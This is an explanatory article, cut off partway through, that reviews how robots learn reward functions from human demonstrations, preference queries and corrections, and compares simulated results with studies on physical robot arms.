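# User studies of reward learners that combine demonstrations with preference queries

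## How a robot learns a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from what that person does or chooses. The machine learns a reward function, which is a rule that scores every possible behaviour and gives higher scores to behaviour the person would like better. Engineers usually write such rules by hand, which can lead to odd behaviour. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, recall a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the whole table. A simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles.

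Some reward learners use both demonstrations and comparisons. The person first shows the robot the task, then answers questions by picking the best of two or more motions the robot displays. Researchers established most of the claimed advantages of this combination, such as needing fewer questions, using computer programs in place of people. They have tested only some of these advantages with real participants.

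### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is one complete run of robot behaviour, a sequence of states and actions. A feature is a measured aspect of a trajectory. In one task that recurs in this work, a Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm, must bring its gripper to a goal while keeping it low over the table and clear of a box. The features are the gripper's average distance to the goal, average height and average distance to the box.

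Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, add up the features along a trajectory ξ to get totals Φ(ξ), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those totals:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The weights w represent how much the person cares about each feature. Someone who worries about the box puts a large weight on clearance, and someone in a hurry puts a large weight on reaching the goal. The designers supply the features in advance, so the robot learns only the weights. They also cap the length of the weight vector at 1, which fixes the scale.

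Treating the reward as a weighted sum of programmed features is a strong assumption. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) give the example of a factory robot arm that must attach a chair leg. If nobody programmed a feature for the leg's angle, no choice of weights can express that the leg should be upright. Mehta and Losey instead use a neural network, which doesn't need a list of features. The weighted sum has the advantage of needing little data, because the robot has only a few weights to learn. Participants in the study by Palan and colleagues spent about 30 minutes teaching the arm. Recent work still uses the weighted sum, including *Asking Smarter Questions* by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026).

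### Three things a person can supply

A demonstration is a trajectory that the person produces by remote control (teleoperation) or by guiding the robot's arm by hand. In a preference query, the robot shows two or more trajectories and the person picks one or ranks them. In a correction, the person pushes or twists the moving arm to fix part of its motion.

Demonstrations, preference queries and corrections can all be treated as choices from a set of options, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. In a query, the options are the trajectories on display. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown, though nobody lists them. In a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given, and the learner turns the actual push into a full trajectory by bending the robot's planned path smoothly through the new point.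 *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback the same way.

### A model of imperfect choice

People fumble demonstrations and sometimes pick the worse of two options. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward. For a demonstration ξ_D it gives

P(ξ_D | w) = exp(β_D R(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β_D R(ξ)), with the sum running over all possible trajectories ξ,

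and for a choice of trajectory A over trajectory B

P(A | w) = exp(β_Q R(A)) / [exp(β_Q R(A)) + exp(β_Q R(B))].

When the rationality coefficient β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. Demonstrations and comparisons have separate coefficients here because steering a robot arm and picking the better of two videos are not equally hard.

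The second formula depends only on β_Q times the difference in reward. With β_Q = 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when it is better by 1, and 55% of the time when it is better by 0.2. With β_Q = 5, a difference of 0.2 is enough for the person to pick the better option 73% of the time. "Noisy" in this literature therefore means that errors are common when the options are nearly equal in reward and become rare as the difference grows.

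Researchers often set the coefficients by judgement, and a later section covers how to estimate them from people. The values can differ widely: in most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02, while their main formula for choices has no coefficient, which is equivalent to a coefficient of 1. At 0.02, a person is only about 2% more likely to demonstrate a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another.

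### Combining the evidence with DemPref

Bayes' rule puts the pieces together. The learner holds a belief, which is a probability for every candidate set of weights, and multiplies it by how well those weights explain each thing the person did:

P(w | all the evidence) ∝ P(w) × P(demonstrations | w) × P(answers | w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the software rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Any correction adds another factor. Multiplying the factors assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the weights are fixed. For example, it assumes that a person giving a second demonstration does not think about the first.

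DemPref, the learner that Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this rule in two stages.

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The software starts from a uniform belief, in which all weight vectors of length up to 1 are equally probable, and updates it on the demonstrations. The result is the prior for the second stage.
3. The software searches for a query that should be informative under the current belief. Two rules for this search, volume removal and information gain, compete in the literature and have a section of their own below.
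4. The person picks a trajectory.
5. The software updates the belief on that answer, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

The original version keeps asking questions until the belief stops changing much. Bıyık and colleagues added a stopping rule that assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stops once even the best available question is worth less than its penalty. Because the belief covers a continuum of weights, the software represents it with a large random sample of weight vectors.

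Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before preference queries yields at least as much information as the reverse order, assuming the Boltzmann model and queries picked by information gain. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, because the robot has no part in choosing it. But the software designs each query around its current belief about the reward, so it can design better queries after demonstrations have improved that belief.

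### A worked example

Suppose there are two features, progress towards the goal and clearance from the box, and more of either is better. The only two candidate reward functions are those of a "hasty" person, who weights progress at 0.8 and clearance at 0.3, and a "careful" person, who weights progress at 0.3 and clearance at 0.8. The arm can make three motions.

| Motion | Progress | Clearance | Reward if hasty | Reward if careful |
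|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Wide | 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The learner starts by assigning a 50% probability to each candidate. The person then demonstrates the direct motion. With β_D = 0.5, a hasty person would show this motion 41.9% of the time and a careful person 25.4%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "hasty" rises to 0.419 / (0.419 + 0.254), or 62%. The demonstration only slightly favors "hasty" because a careful person with a clumsy controller could easily have produced the same motion.

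The learner then asks the person to choose between the direct and wide motions. Their rewards differ by 1 under both candidates, but direct has the higher reward for a hasty person and wide for a careful one. With β_Q = 1, a hasty person picks direct 73% of the time and a careful person 27% of the time. The person picks direct, so the learner multiplies each candidate's current probability by the probability of that answer, giving 0.62 × 0.73 for "hasty" and 0.38 × 0.27 for "careful". After rescaling, the probability of "hasty" is 82%. If the person had picked wide, it would have dropped to 38%. A hasty person gives that misleading answer about one time in four, which is why the learner needs several queries.

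If the query instead compares two motions so similar that the gap is only 0.2, the same answer in favour of the more direct one moves the belief from 62% to 67%. The robot learns much less from the same amount of effort by the person.

In this example, the sum in the denominator of the demonstration formula is the same for both candidates, so it cancels. In general the sum varies with the weights, but both DemPref papers omit it from the update and score each weight vector by the numerator alone. This simplification of the full Boltzmann formula is exact only when the sums are equal.

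### Why use both sources

Reward learners combine demonstrations with preference queries because the two have opposite weaknesses. Demonstrations are hard to give on an arm with many joints, because a joystick has far fewer directions of movement than the arm has joints. The Stanford AI Lab blog post on DemPref describes a user with long experience of controlling robots whose demonstration was choppy and stopped short of the goal. People also do not always want a robot to behave as they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they drive themselves.

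Choosing between two finished motions requires no motor skill, and the person judges the robot's own behaviour, but each answer carries little information. A choice between two options yields at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a perfectly balanced yes-or-no question. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for these methods, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection in one trajectory and slows down in another. The user's choice between them gives the robot no more than that one bit, and noise reduces the amount much further. In the worked example, the query with a gap of 1 yields about 0.15 bits on average, and the query with a gap of 0.2 yields about 0.007.

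Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparisons and demonstrations in a small grid world, where a robot must reach a goal without crossing a rug. Preferring a path around the rug to a path over it rules out every reward function that rewards walking on the rug. It doesn't show whether the goal matters, since both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around also rules out reward functions that penalize reaching the goal, because the person chose that path over more alternatives, including paths that end elsewhere.

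How informative a demonstration is depends on the demonstrator, though. In the worked example, the demonstration shifted the robot's belief less than the answer did, multiplying the odds in favour of "hasty" by 1.6 rather than 2.7. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found more generally, in simulation, that when people are very noisy, the robot learns more from comparisons than from demonstrations, even with the same coefficient for both. They conclude that starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, as DemPref does, is not a safe rule of thumb. This does not contradict the proof about ordering, which assumes that the robot will use both sources. Whether a demonstration is worth asking for at all is a separate question, and the answer depends on how well people can give one.

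### The simulated user

Researchers very often test a reward learner with a simulated user, a program with a known reward function that gives demonstrations and answers queries in place of a person. In the DemPref experiments, the researchers fix a set of true weights, and an optimiser plans a trajectory with high reward under those weights to serve as the demonstration. For each query, the program computes the reward of both options and picks an answer at random, using the probabilities given by the Boltzmann formula.

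A simulated user costs almost nothing and does not get tired, so Bıyık and colleagues could repeat some experiments 100 times with different random rewards. Experimenters can also test two learners with exactly the same teacher. Most importantly, the experimenter knows the true reward weights and can measure alignment, the average cosine similarity between the true weights and the learned ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A real participant has no weight vector to compare against, unless the experimenter tells that person which reward to pursue. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the same two reasons for using simulated teachers: real input is too slow for testing many algorithms, and the real reward is unavailable.

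They also warn that a teacher who always picks the better option is unrealistic. Their benchmark therefore includes teachers who choose the option they don't prefer on a random one in ten answers, who give extra weight to the end of a clip, or who decline to answer when both options are poor.

A harder problem remains even when the simulated user makes mistakes, because in many simulations the learner's model of the user is correct by construction. The APReL library separates the actual human from the model of a human that the learner assumes, but many simulations use the same equation for both. The program draws its answers from the Boltzmann formula, and the learner interprets them with that formula, often with the same coefficient. The demonstrations are also unrealistically good, since an optimiser produces them without having to control a robot with a joystick. Merker and colleagues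 use a more elaborate simulated human, which can neglect some features when it demonstrates. Yet when the simulated robot asks it to attend to particular features, it attends to those and nothing else, which real participants may not do.

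## What experiments with simulated users claimed

### Fewer queries after one demonstration

The main claimed benefit of DemPref is that a person who gives one demonstration has to answer many fewer questions. Palan and colleagues tested this with simulated users on three tasks. Driver is a two-dimensional highway simulator, with features for the car's position in its lane, speed, heading and distance to other cars. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to reach a landing pad, and the features are its average and final distance from the pad, its angle and its velocity. Fetch Reach simulates the arm task from the previous section.

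For each task, the researchers chose one set of true weights that seemed reasonable to them. The learner began with zero, one or three demonstrations, then asked queries selected by volume removal. The researchers ran each condition eight times. The table shows how many queries the learner needed to reach the same alignment with and without a demonstration.

| Task | Queries after one demonstration | Queries without a demonstration |
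|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch Reach | 10 | 20 |

These savings are large, but the query count leaves out the effort of giving the demonstration. The figures of 30 and 35 are also odd, because Palan and colleagues describe runs of 25 queries and do not explain how they got beyond that. Every run on a task used the same true weights, so the eight runs can show how much the result depends on chance but not whether it holds for people who want different things. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), reports the same experiment with the same figures, as do Bıyık and colleagues, so neither account is a replication.

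More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one on Lunar Lander, but on Driver only during the first 10 queries. On Fetch Reach, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give on Fetch Reach, so three demonstrations concentrate the learner's belief on the wrong rewards, which the queries then have to correct. They recommend a single demonstration. An optimiser produced the demonstrations in this experiment, so "harder" must mean harder for an optimiser, and a person steering the arm from a keyboard has additional problems.

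Another possible cause is the simplification from the previous section, where the learner scores weights using only the numerator of the Boltzmann formula. The learner's belief then peaks at weights that point in the same direction as the demonstration's feature totals, and each extra demonstration sharpens the peak. These weights can be wrong even if the demonstration is perfect.

The worked example from the previous section shows how the simplified formula can go wrong. Suppose the engineer had measured clearance from a different zero point, so that all three motions scored 10 more on it. Nobody's ranking of the motions would change, and the full formula would still put "hasty" at 62% after a demonstration of the direct motion. The simplified formula would put it at 12%, and below 1% after three such demonstrations, because it treats a large clearance total as evidence for a large clearance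 weight. It is unknown whether anything like this happened on Fetch Reach, but it would produce the same pattern even if the demonstrations were faultless.

### Rankings and iterated correction

Because a choice between two options reveals little, Palan and colleagues also tried to get more information from each query. One way is to show more options and ask the person to rank them all. The learner treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on, with each choice following the Boltzmann formula.

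Experiments on Driver and Lunar Lander compared learning from full rankings with learning from the top choice alone, using queries of three or five options and no demonstrations. In both cases the learner improved faster from full rankings. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. This is plausible because three options can be ranked in six ways and a pick from five has five possible answers, so an answer can carry at most 2.6 or 2.3 bits, respectively. A ranking takes a simulated user no more effort than a pick, but a person has to make extra judgements, which the experiments didn't measure because they counted only queries.

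The second idea, iterated correction, addresses a weakness in how the software searches for queries. On complicated tasks the search can get stuck and produce two trajectories that are both poor, and the person's choice between them then reveals little. Iterated correction keeps the demonstration in play:

1. The software generates two new trajectories and shows them together with the demonstration.
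2. The person ranks all three.
3. The trajectory in first place takes over the demonstration's role in the next query.

With iterated correction, every query contains at least one reasonable option, which tends to improve over time. To see when this helps most, Palan and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations per task and kept the best and the worst, judged by the alignment they led to. The table shows how many queries the learner needed without iterated correction to match the result of 10 queries with it.

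| Task | Worst demonstration | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | far more than 25 | about 20 |
| Lunar Lander | about 20 | about 15 (difference not significant) |

The gain is bigger when the demonstration is bad. Palan and colleagues suggest this is because volume removal selects varied options, so anything better than a good demonstration would be too similar to it for the software to propose, whereas many trajectories are both better than a bad demonstration and different from it.

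Some of the gain from iterated correction may come from collecting rankings of three options, whereas the standard method collects choices between two. Palan and colleagues do not say whether they controlled for this difference, and their own ranking experiment shows that rankings help by themselves. They also left iterated correction out of their study with people.

### Why demonstrations should come first

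Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof, mentioned in the previous section, that a learner should use demonstrations before it asks queries. The argument is short. Let I(w; X) be the average number of bits that evidence X provides about the weights w, let D be the demonstrations and let A be the answers to the queries. The total information splits into two parts:

I(w; D and A) = I(w; D) + I(w; A given D)

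The total doesn't depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, so the same split works for a learner that asked its queries first. The first part, I(w; D), is the same for both learners, but the second part differs because they asked different queries. The learner that started with demonstrations picked its queries to be informative given D, while the other picked them without knowing D. The second part should therefore be at least as large for the learner that started with demonstrations.

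This argument holds for a single query but needs an extra assumption for a series. DemPref picks the best next query each time without planning further ahead, which may not produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that this step-by-step approach has no guarantee for information gain. A learner that planned the whole series perfectly could never do worse by having the demonstrations early, since it could ignore them when choosing its queries, but DemPref could in principle.

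The proof also takes the demonstration as fixed, but someone who has just watched 15 pairs of robot motions might give a different, perhaps better, demonstration than someone who hasn't. The journal paper frames the question as when a robot should *obtain* a set of demonstrations. In his thesis, Bıyık frames it more carefully as when a robot should *use* them, and the proof supports this narrower version.

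Bıyık and colleagues then tested how much the order of demonstrations and queries matters. They used Driver, Fetch Reach, an abstract control problem and Tosser, in which a simulated robot throws an object into baskets. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and gave the learner 15 queries, which allowed the answer "about equal". One learner received a demonstration at the start. For a second, the researchers measured after each query what the alignment would be if the same demonstration were added at that point. A third received no demonstration.

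Including a demonstration made a clear difference, especially in the first few queries. Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but Bıyık and colleagues describe the differences as small, particularly on Fetch Reach. They used only one demonstration so that a difference would show, because with several the two orders become nearly indistinguishable. Designers therefore have reason to put the demonstration first when that is easy, but not when it would inconvenience the person much.

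### When to stop asking

The same paper's stopping rule ends the questions once every possible query has a cost greater than its expected information, both measured in bits. Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping at this point is optimal. They reason that answers overlap in what they reveal, so a query is expected to provide less information after other answers than it would now. If every query's cost already exceeds its expected information, the same will be true of any series of queries.

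This holds if the robot fixes the whole series in advance. But DemPref picks each query after hearing the previous answer, and an answer can make a particular follow-up more valuable. Suppose four reward functions are equally probable and the person never makes mistakes. Question 1 separates the first two from the last two, so it is worth 1 bit, and its cost is 1.01. Question 2 separates the first from the other three, so it is worth 0.81 bits, and its cost is 0.82. Neither is worth asking, so the rule stops. But if the answer to question 1 points to the first two, question 2 becomes worth a full bit. Asking question 1, and then question 2 only after that answer, has an average net gain of 0.08 bits. The rule is a sensible heuristic, but it can stop slightly too early even with a perfect model of the person.

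Bıyık and colleagues gave queries a lower penalty when the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, on the theory that people find such queries easier to interpret. On all four simulated tasks, the stopping rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest. Results were similar when every query had the same penalty.

The test favoured the rule, though. To set the cost, the researchers simulated 100 users and looked for the value that made the rule stop once alignment had levelled off. Nobody can do that with real people, whose true weights are unknown. The researchers also scored the rule on the same quantity it tries to maximise, computed from the learner's own beliefs. A person would more likely judge the rule by whether the robot behaves well when it stops asking, and by how tedious the questions were.

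### Three kinds of feedback and missing features

Mehta and Losey tested a different learner, a neural network trained to score the person's demonstration or correction above slightly distorted copies of it, and to give higher scores to trajectories the person ranked higher. In their first experiment, 15 simulated humans taught a seven-jointed robot arm to carry a cup of coffee to a goal while staying close to the table or away from a laptop. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the learned motion earns than the best possible one.

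Every version of the learner got six interactions. Versions with one kind of feedback got six of that kind, versions with two kinds got three of each, and the full version got two demonstrations, two corrections and two preference answers. The full version had lower regret than each of the other six.

Among the partial versions, corrections alone led to lower regret than preferences combined with either demonstrations or corrections, so mixing types of feedback did not always help. Mehta and Losey attribute the strength of corrections to timing. The robot retrained after each correction, so the next one could address whatever was still wrong, whereas it received all the demonstrations before it learned anything. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of feedback from the effect of its timing. It also counts a full demonstration and a choice between two motions as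 one interaction each, which puts preferences at a disadvantage because six choices provide at most six bits. A comparison with equal teaching time could give a different result.

Their other main experiment tested DemPref. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 humans who cared to varying degrees about three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each human gave one demonstration and answered 10 queries. When DemPref had all three features, it beat the neural network, which was given none of them. When the researchers removed one feature, DemPref ended up worse than the network, and its regret rose as it received more answers.

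Suppose a person picks a trajectory because it stays away from the ball, but the learner has no feature for the ball. It can attribute the choice only to the features it has, those for the bowl and the table, so it adjusts their weights. Each new answer makes the learner more confident, even when the weights are wrong, so asking more questions cannot fix the error.

A similar experiment with demonstrations and corrections gave comparable results. When all features were known, two feature-based learners matched or beat the network. When one or all features were missing, the network had significantly lower regret in all but one comparison. In the 500-human experiment, the network learned faster when the robot picked queries by information gain rather than at random, and it did better with preference answers than with the demonstration alone.

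### What the simulated teachers made easy

As the previous section explained, a simulated user can make a learner look better than it is. This effect varies between claims because they depend on different parts of the simulation.

The demonstrations were the least realistic part. For the test of ordering, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random queries and used the trajectory among them that the simulated user liked best, instead of running an optimiser. They also raised the rationality coefficient for demonstrations from 0.02 to 0.2, reasoning that there were no human control errors. At 0.2, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory 22% more likely as a demonstration, up from 2% at 0.02. The simulated teacher was therefore nearly flawless, and they set the learner to trust it accordingly. This favours claims about the value of demonstrations, especially the saving of 10 to 25 queries.

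The simulated answers were more realistic because they included errors, though only of the kind the learner expects. Palan and colleagues list coefficients of 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for choices, while Bıyık and colleagues list 0.02 and 1 for the same results. The ratio is identical, so rescaling the features by a factor of five could explain the difference, though neither group mentions doing so. With either set of coefficients, the learner was given the simulated user's exact level of reliability.

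The stopping rule depends most on users making no more mistakes than the model expects. If real people make more, the learner will overestimate how much it has learned and stop too soon. Simulation also favors rankings, because a program can put five trajectories in order without tiring or losing track of one.

Iterated correction may help real users more than it helped simulated ones, provided real users can rank three motions reliably. In simulation, it helped most when the demonstration was poor, and people controlling a robot arm often give poor demonstrations.

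The missing-feature result seems the most likely to carry over to people. Mehta and Losey produced it by deliberately removing a feature from the learner's model, and it doesn't depend on a skilled teacher. With real users, a designer can cause the same problem by overlooking a feature, and nobody can be sure that the list of features is complete.

### The claims to check

Stated so that a study with people could support or contradict them, the claims are:

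1. One demonstration saves at least half of the preference queries needed to reach a given alignment.
2. On tasks that are hard to demonstrate, one demonstration is better than three.
3. A full ranking of the options teaches the robot more per query than a pick of the best one.
4. Keeping the demonstration as an option in each query speeds up learning, most of all when the demonstration is poor.
5. Using demonstrations before queries works at least as well as the reverse order, and slightly better in practice.
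6. A robot that weighs information against cost stops asking at close to the right moment.
7. For the same number of interactions, demonstrations, corrections and preferences together beat any one or two of them.
8. DemPref beats a neural network when it has every relevant feature. When one is missing, it loses to the network and gets worse with more answers.
9. A neural network learns faster from queries chosen by information gain than from random ones.

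## Whole systems compared by people teaching physical robots

Testing these claims on people takes time, because each participant has to teach a robot. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most robotics research on learning from human preferences uses a programmed reward function instead of real people because of the cost. Two teams, Palan and colleagues and Mehta and Losey, each asked 15 people to teach a seven-jointed robot arm using the team's own learner and at least one rival. In both studies, the team's own learner did better. But neither study included a version of the team's learner with one kind of feedback removed, which is the comparison that most of the simulated claims rest on.

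### DemPref against demonstrations alone

Palan and colleagues compared DemPref with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which learns a reward function from demonstrations alone. Participants gave the IRL system five demonstrations. They gave DemPref one demonstration and then answered 15 queries selected by volume removal. Because DemPref takes its first stage from Bayesian IRL, the study mainly compares adding 15 queries to one demonstration with adding four more demonstrations.

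Each of the 15 participants, 11 men and four women, taught the robot with both systems. Six had worked with robots before, but none had seen DemPref. The researchers varied which system came first so that practice at the controls would not favour either one.

The task was the Fetch arm task described earlier, but on a real robot and with a block as the obstacle. After some time to get used to the controls, participants steered the gripper with a keyboard.

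After each participant finished teaching, the software trained the robot in simulation to maximise the learned reward with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The physical robot then performed three runs for each system. The researchers changed the scene for these runs because a reward function can produce good behaviour in the scene where it was taught and bad behaviour elsewhere. They used two altered scenes, balanced across participants.

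After watching each set of runs, participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale:

- The robot accomplished the task well.
- The robot did what they wanted.
- It was easy to train the robot with this system.
- They would want to use this system again.

Participants also said which robot did the task better and which system they would prefer for a similar task. They favoured DemPref on both questions (p = 0.0201 for each). A later section examines how strong that result is with 15 people. The systems did not differ significantly in ease of training (p = 0.297).

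All of these outcomes are participants' opinions. Palan and colleagues did not report how close the gripper came to the goal or how often it hit the block, although both can be measured without knowing anyone's true reward. Participants also knew which system had produced which robot, since they rated the training and the behaviour together. Someone who had just struggled to give five demonstrations with a keyboard might judge the resulting robot more harshly. To prevent collisions, the researchers also kept the table much lower than intended during the test runs. They told participants, but this must have made it harder to judge whether the arm was staying low enough.

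### Equal in simulation but not with people

Palan and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and queries so that, in simulation, a simulated user would bring both systems to about the same alignment with the true reward. If the participants had behaved like the simulated user, their opinions should have been roughly evenly split. Instead, they clearly favoured DemPref, so the simulation seems to have underestimated its advantage over IRL.

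DemPref could have beaten a single demonstration just by receiving more information. In this comparison, the simulated user had given each system about the same amount of useful information, so the gap must come from something the simulation left out. The matching did not equalise the participants' time or effort, though, and the paper does not break down teaching time by system.

The simulations' most obvious omission is the difficulty of controlling the arm, since an optimiser produced the demonstrations. Palan and colleagues report that many human participants struggled. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot", and another found the IRL system difficult for someone who is not "kinetically gifted". The IRL system learned only from these demonstrations, while DemPref used just one and could then correct its belief using answers to preference queries, which required no steering.

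The researchers also kept the rationality coefficient for demonstrations at 0.1 in both the simulations and the user study, so the learner gave a beginner's keyboard demonstrations the same weight as the optimiser's.

### Why the IRL robot stayed away from the goal

The IRL robot did worse than the researchers expected, and in many cases it did not try to reach the goal. They found that IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one altered scene, the block was closer to the robot than it had been during teaching. With the learned weights, the penalty for passing near the block was larger than the reward for reaching the goal, so the robot's best option was to stay put.

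This can happen even when two systems have the same alignment. Suppose a person cares equally about progress and clearance, with a weight of 0.71 on each. One learner gives progress a weight of 0.87 and clearance 0.50, and another has these weights reversed. Both have an alignment of 0.97 with the person's true weights. The table shows the net reward for reaching the goal, which adds 1 unit of progress but reduces clearance. The robot reaches for the goal only if this number is positive.

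| Scene | True weights | Too much weight on progress | Too much weight on clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching scene (costs 0.5 units of clearance) | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Block moved closer (costs 0.8 units) | 0.14 | 0.47 | −0.19 |

In the teaching scene, both robots do what the person wants. When the block moves closer, the robot that overweights clearance doesn't move. So equal alignment in simulation doesn't guarantee that people will like two systems equally in a new scene. The altered scenes could explain some of the gap between the simulation and the study, and that part would have appeared even if the participants had been excellent demonstrators.

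Palan and colleagues describe the problem as something like overfitting to the teaching scene, and expect IRL to overcome it with better features and more varied scenes. That is plausible, since all five demonstrations took place around the same block. When a person always steers widely around the block, the learner cannot tell whether they would accept a closer path if it were the only one.

The simplified formula from the previous sections could also be responsible, because it makes the learned weights point in the same direction as the demonstrations' feature totals. The rationality coefficient changes the learner's confidence but not this direction, so a more realistic coefficient would not have changed what the IRL robot optimized for.

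This could go badly wrong on the Fetch task. Suppose the features are plain distances, and a good demonstration has an average distance to the goal of 0.2, an average height of 0.1 and an average distance from the block of 0.5. The learned weights then point in the direction (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). They correctly reward the robot for keeping away from the block, but they also reward it for keeping away from the goal. Their cosine similarity with the weights that the researchers used for their simulated Fetch user, (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9), is still 0.49. A learner that avoids the goal would therefore appear to have made a lot of progress on the alignment measure, since a learner that knows nothing scores about 0.

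Preference answers do not have this flaw, because the choice formula uses only the differences between two trajectories. Two of the researchers' supplementary videos together show a query in which one motion goes towards the goal and the other away from it. The answer directly shows whether being close to the goal is good.

This would explain why IRL ignored the goal and why DemPref, as the researchers observed, had this problem much less. It is only a conjecture, because the researchers may have rescaled the features and do not say whether the IRL system used the simplified formula. Their published code could settle the question. If the conjecture is right, part of DemPref's win came from a fault in the IRL system, and IRL with the full formula would have performed better.

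Palan and colleagues suggest more generally that learning from preferences may cope better than IRL with poor features and a lack of variety in the teaching scenes, but they say a rigorous test is beyond the scope of their paper. Answers may help when features are badly scaled, but Mehta and Losey's simulation suggests that they can't make up for a missing feature. In that case, DemPref got worse with more answers.

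### Waiting for the questions

The study found no significant difference in ease between the systems, even though people had a lot of trouble with the keyboard and DemPref needed one demonstration instead of five. This does not show that the systems were equally easy, since a study of 15 people can fail to detect a moderate difference. But the comments suggest that DemPref was difficult in other ways.

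The software took about 45 seconds to generate each query, so participants who answered 15 queries waited about 11 minutes in total. Several complained about the wait, including one who wished the queries were faster to generate and another who said the system would be better if it took less time. The simulations counted queries and did not account for this waiting time.

Engineering can reduce the waiting time. Bıyık and colleagues later sped up the search by choosing from a set of queries with precomputed features. A faster system might have scored better on ease.

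A faster computer would not fix another complaint. One participant found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked, and suggested that the robot point out, for example, which motion avoided collisions better. The motions could also be jagged because the software had trouble searching for good ones, as the researchers note about their videos of an example query. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the participant's difficulty to volume removal, which can produce questions that are very hard for people to answer. The next section covers their experiments on this problem.

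### Whether the demonstration helped

The main claim from simulation was that one demonstration reduces the number of queries needed by at least half. The user study could not test this claim because both systems received at least one demonstration. Measuring what the demonstration added to DemPref would have required sessions with queries and no demonstration.

The study doesn't show how much the demonstration helped. It may have added little, because many participants gave poor demonstrations and the learner trusted those demonstrations too much. Fifteen queries alone might have produced a robot that people liked just as well, and might also have beaten five bad demonstrations. But even a clumsy demonstration may have saved many queries by showing roughly where the gripper should go.

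If the demonstration contributes little, a designer could leave out the keyboard and spare people the part they complained about most. On the simulated Fetch task, the demonstration saved 10 queries. At 45 seconds each, those queries would have added seven or eight minutes of waiting, which some participants might have preferred to learning the controls.

The researchers also left out iterated correction, their method of keeping the best trajectory so far as an option in each query. It would have been worth testing because it helped most in simulation when the demonstration was poor, and the study had many poor demonstrations. Participants would have had to rank three motions per query instead of choosing between two, so the test would also have shown whether the faster learning was worth the extra effort.

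### Four learners on a Franka arm

Mehta and Losey gave participants a better way to demonstrate, kinesthetic teaching, in which they took hold of a Franka Emika arm and guided it through the motion. Participants could also correct the arm's motion by hand. The researchers' own learner was the neural network described earlier.

The 15 participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 25. The researchers split them into three groups of five, each with one task. The first task was to carry a cup to a goal while staying close to the table, and the second was to reach a goal while keeping away from the participant. In the third, which had not appeared in the simulations, the arm had to make a scooping motion with a cup and then pour at the goal. The researchers asked participants to move the goal within a marked area between interactions to give the robot more varied examples.

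Every participant taught the group's task to four learners, starting from scratch each time and in an order that varied between participants. Three of the four were existing methods:

- Behaviour cloning copies the person's actions directly, without learning a reward function. In the version used here, the person can also step in to correct the robot.
- Adversarial IRL learns a reward function, trains the robot to maximise it, and compares the resulting behaviour with the person's.
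- A method that other researchers developed for Atari games trains the robot to imitate demonstrations, shows samples of its behaviour, and learns a reward function from the person's preferences between them.

Each learner received six interactions. The table also shows roughly how long it took from the start of teaching until the robot could do the task by itself.

| Learner | Input from each participant | Time |
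|---|---|---|
| The new learner | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 preference answers | about 10 minutes |
| Behaviour cloning | 6 demonstrations | about 10 minutes |
| Adversarial IRL | 6 demonstrations | more than 15 minutes |
| Atari method | 2 demonstrations, 4 preference answers | more than 15 minutes |

### How well the robots learned

Mehta and Losey assigned the tasks, so they could define a true reward and measure regret. Unlike the DemPref study, theirs therefore had an outcome that did not depend on anyone's opinion. But regret measures success at the task as the researchers defined it. If a participant wanted the arm to keep farther away than the researchers had in mind, a robot that learned this correctly would still score worse.

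The choice of learner had a significant effect on regret (F(3,12) = 6.942, p < 0.05), and the new learner had the lowest average regret on all three tasks. It did significantly better than adversarial IRL and the Atari method on every task, but significantly better than behaviour cloning only on the task of keeping away from the participant.

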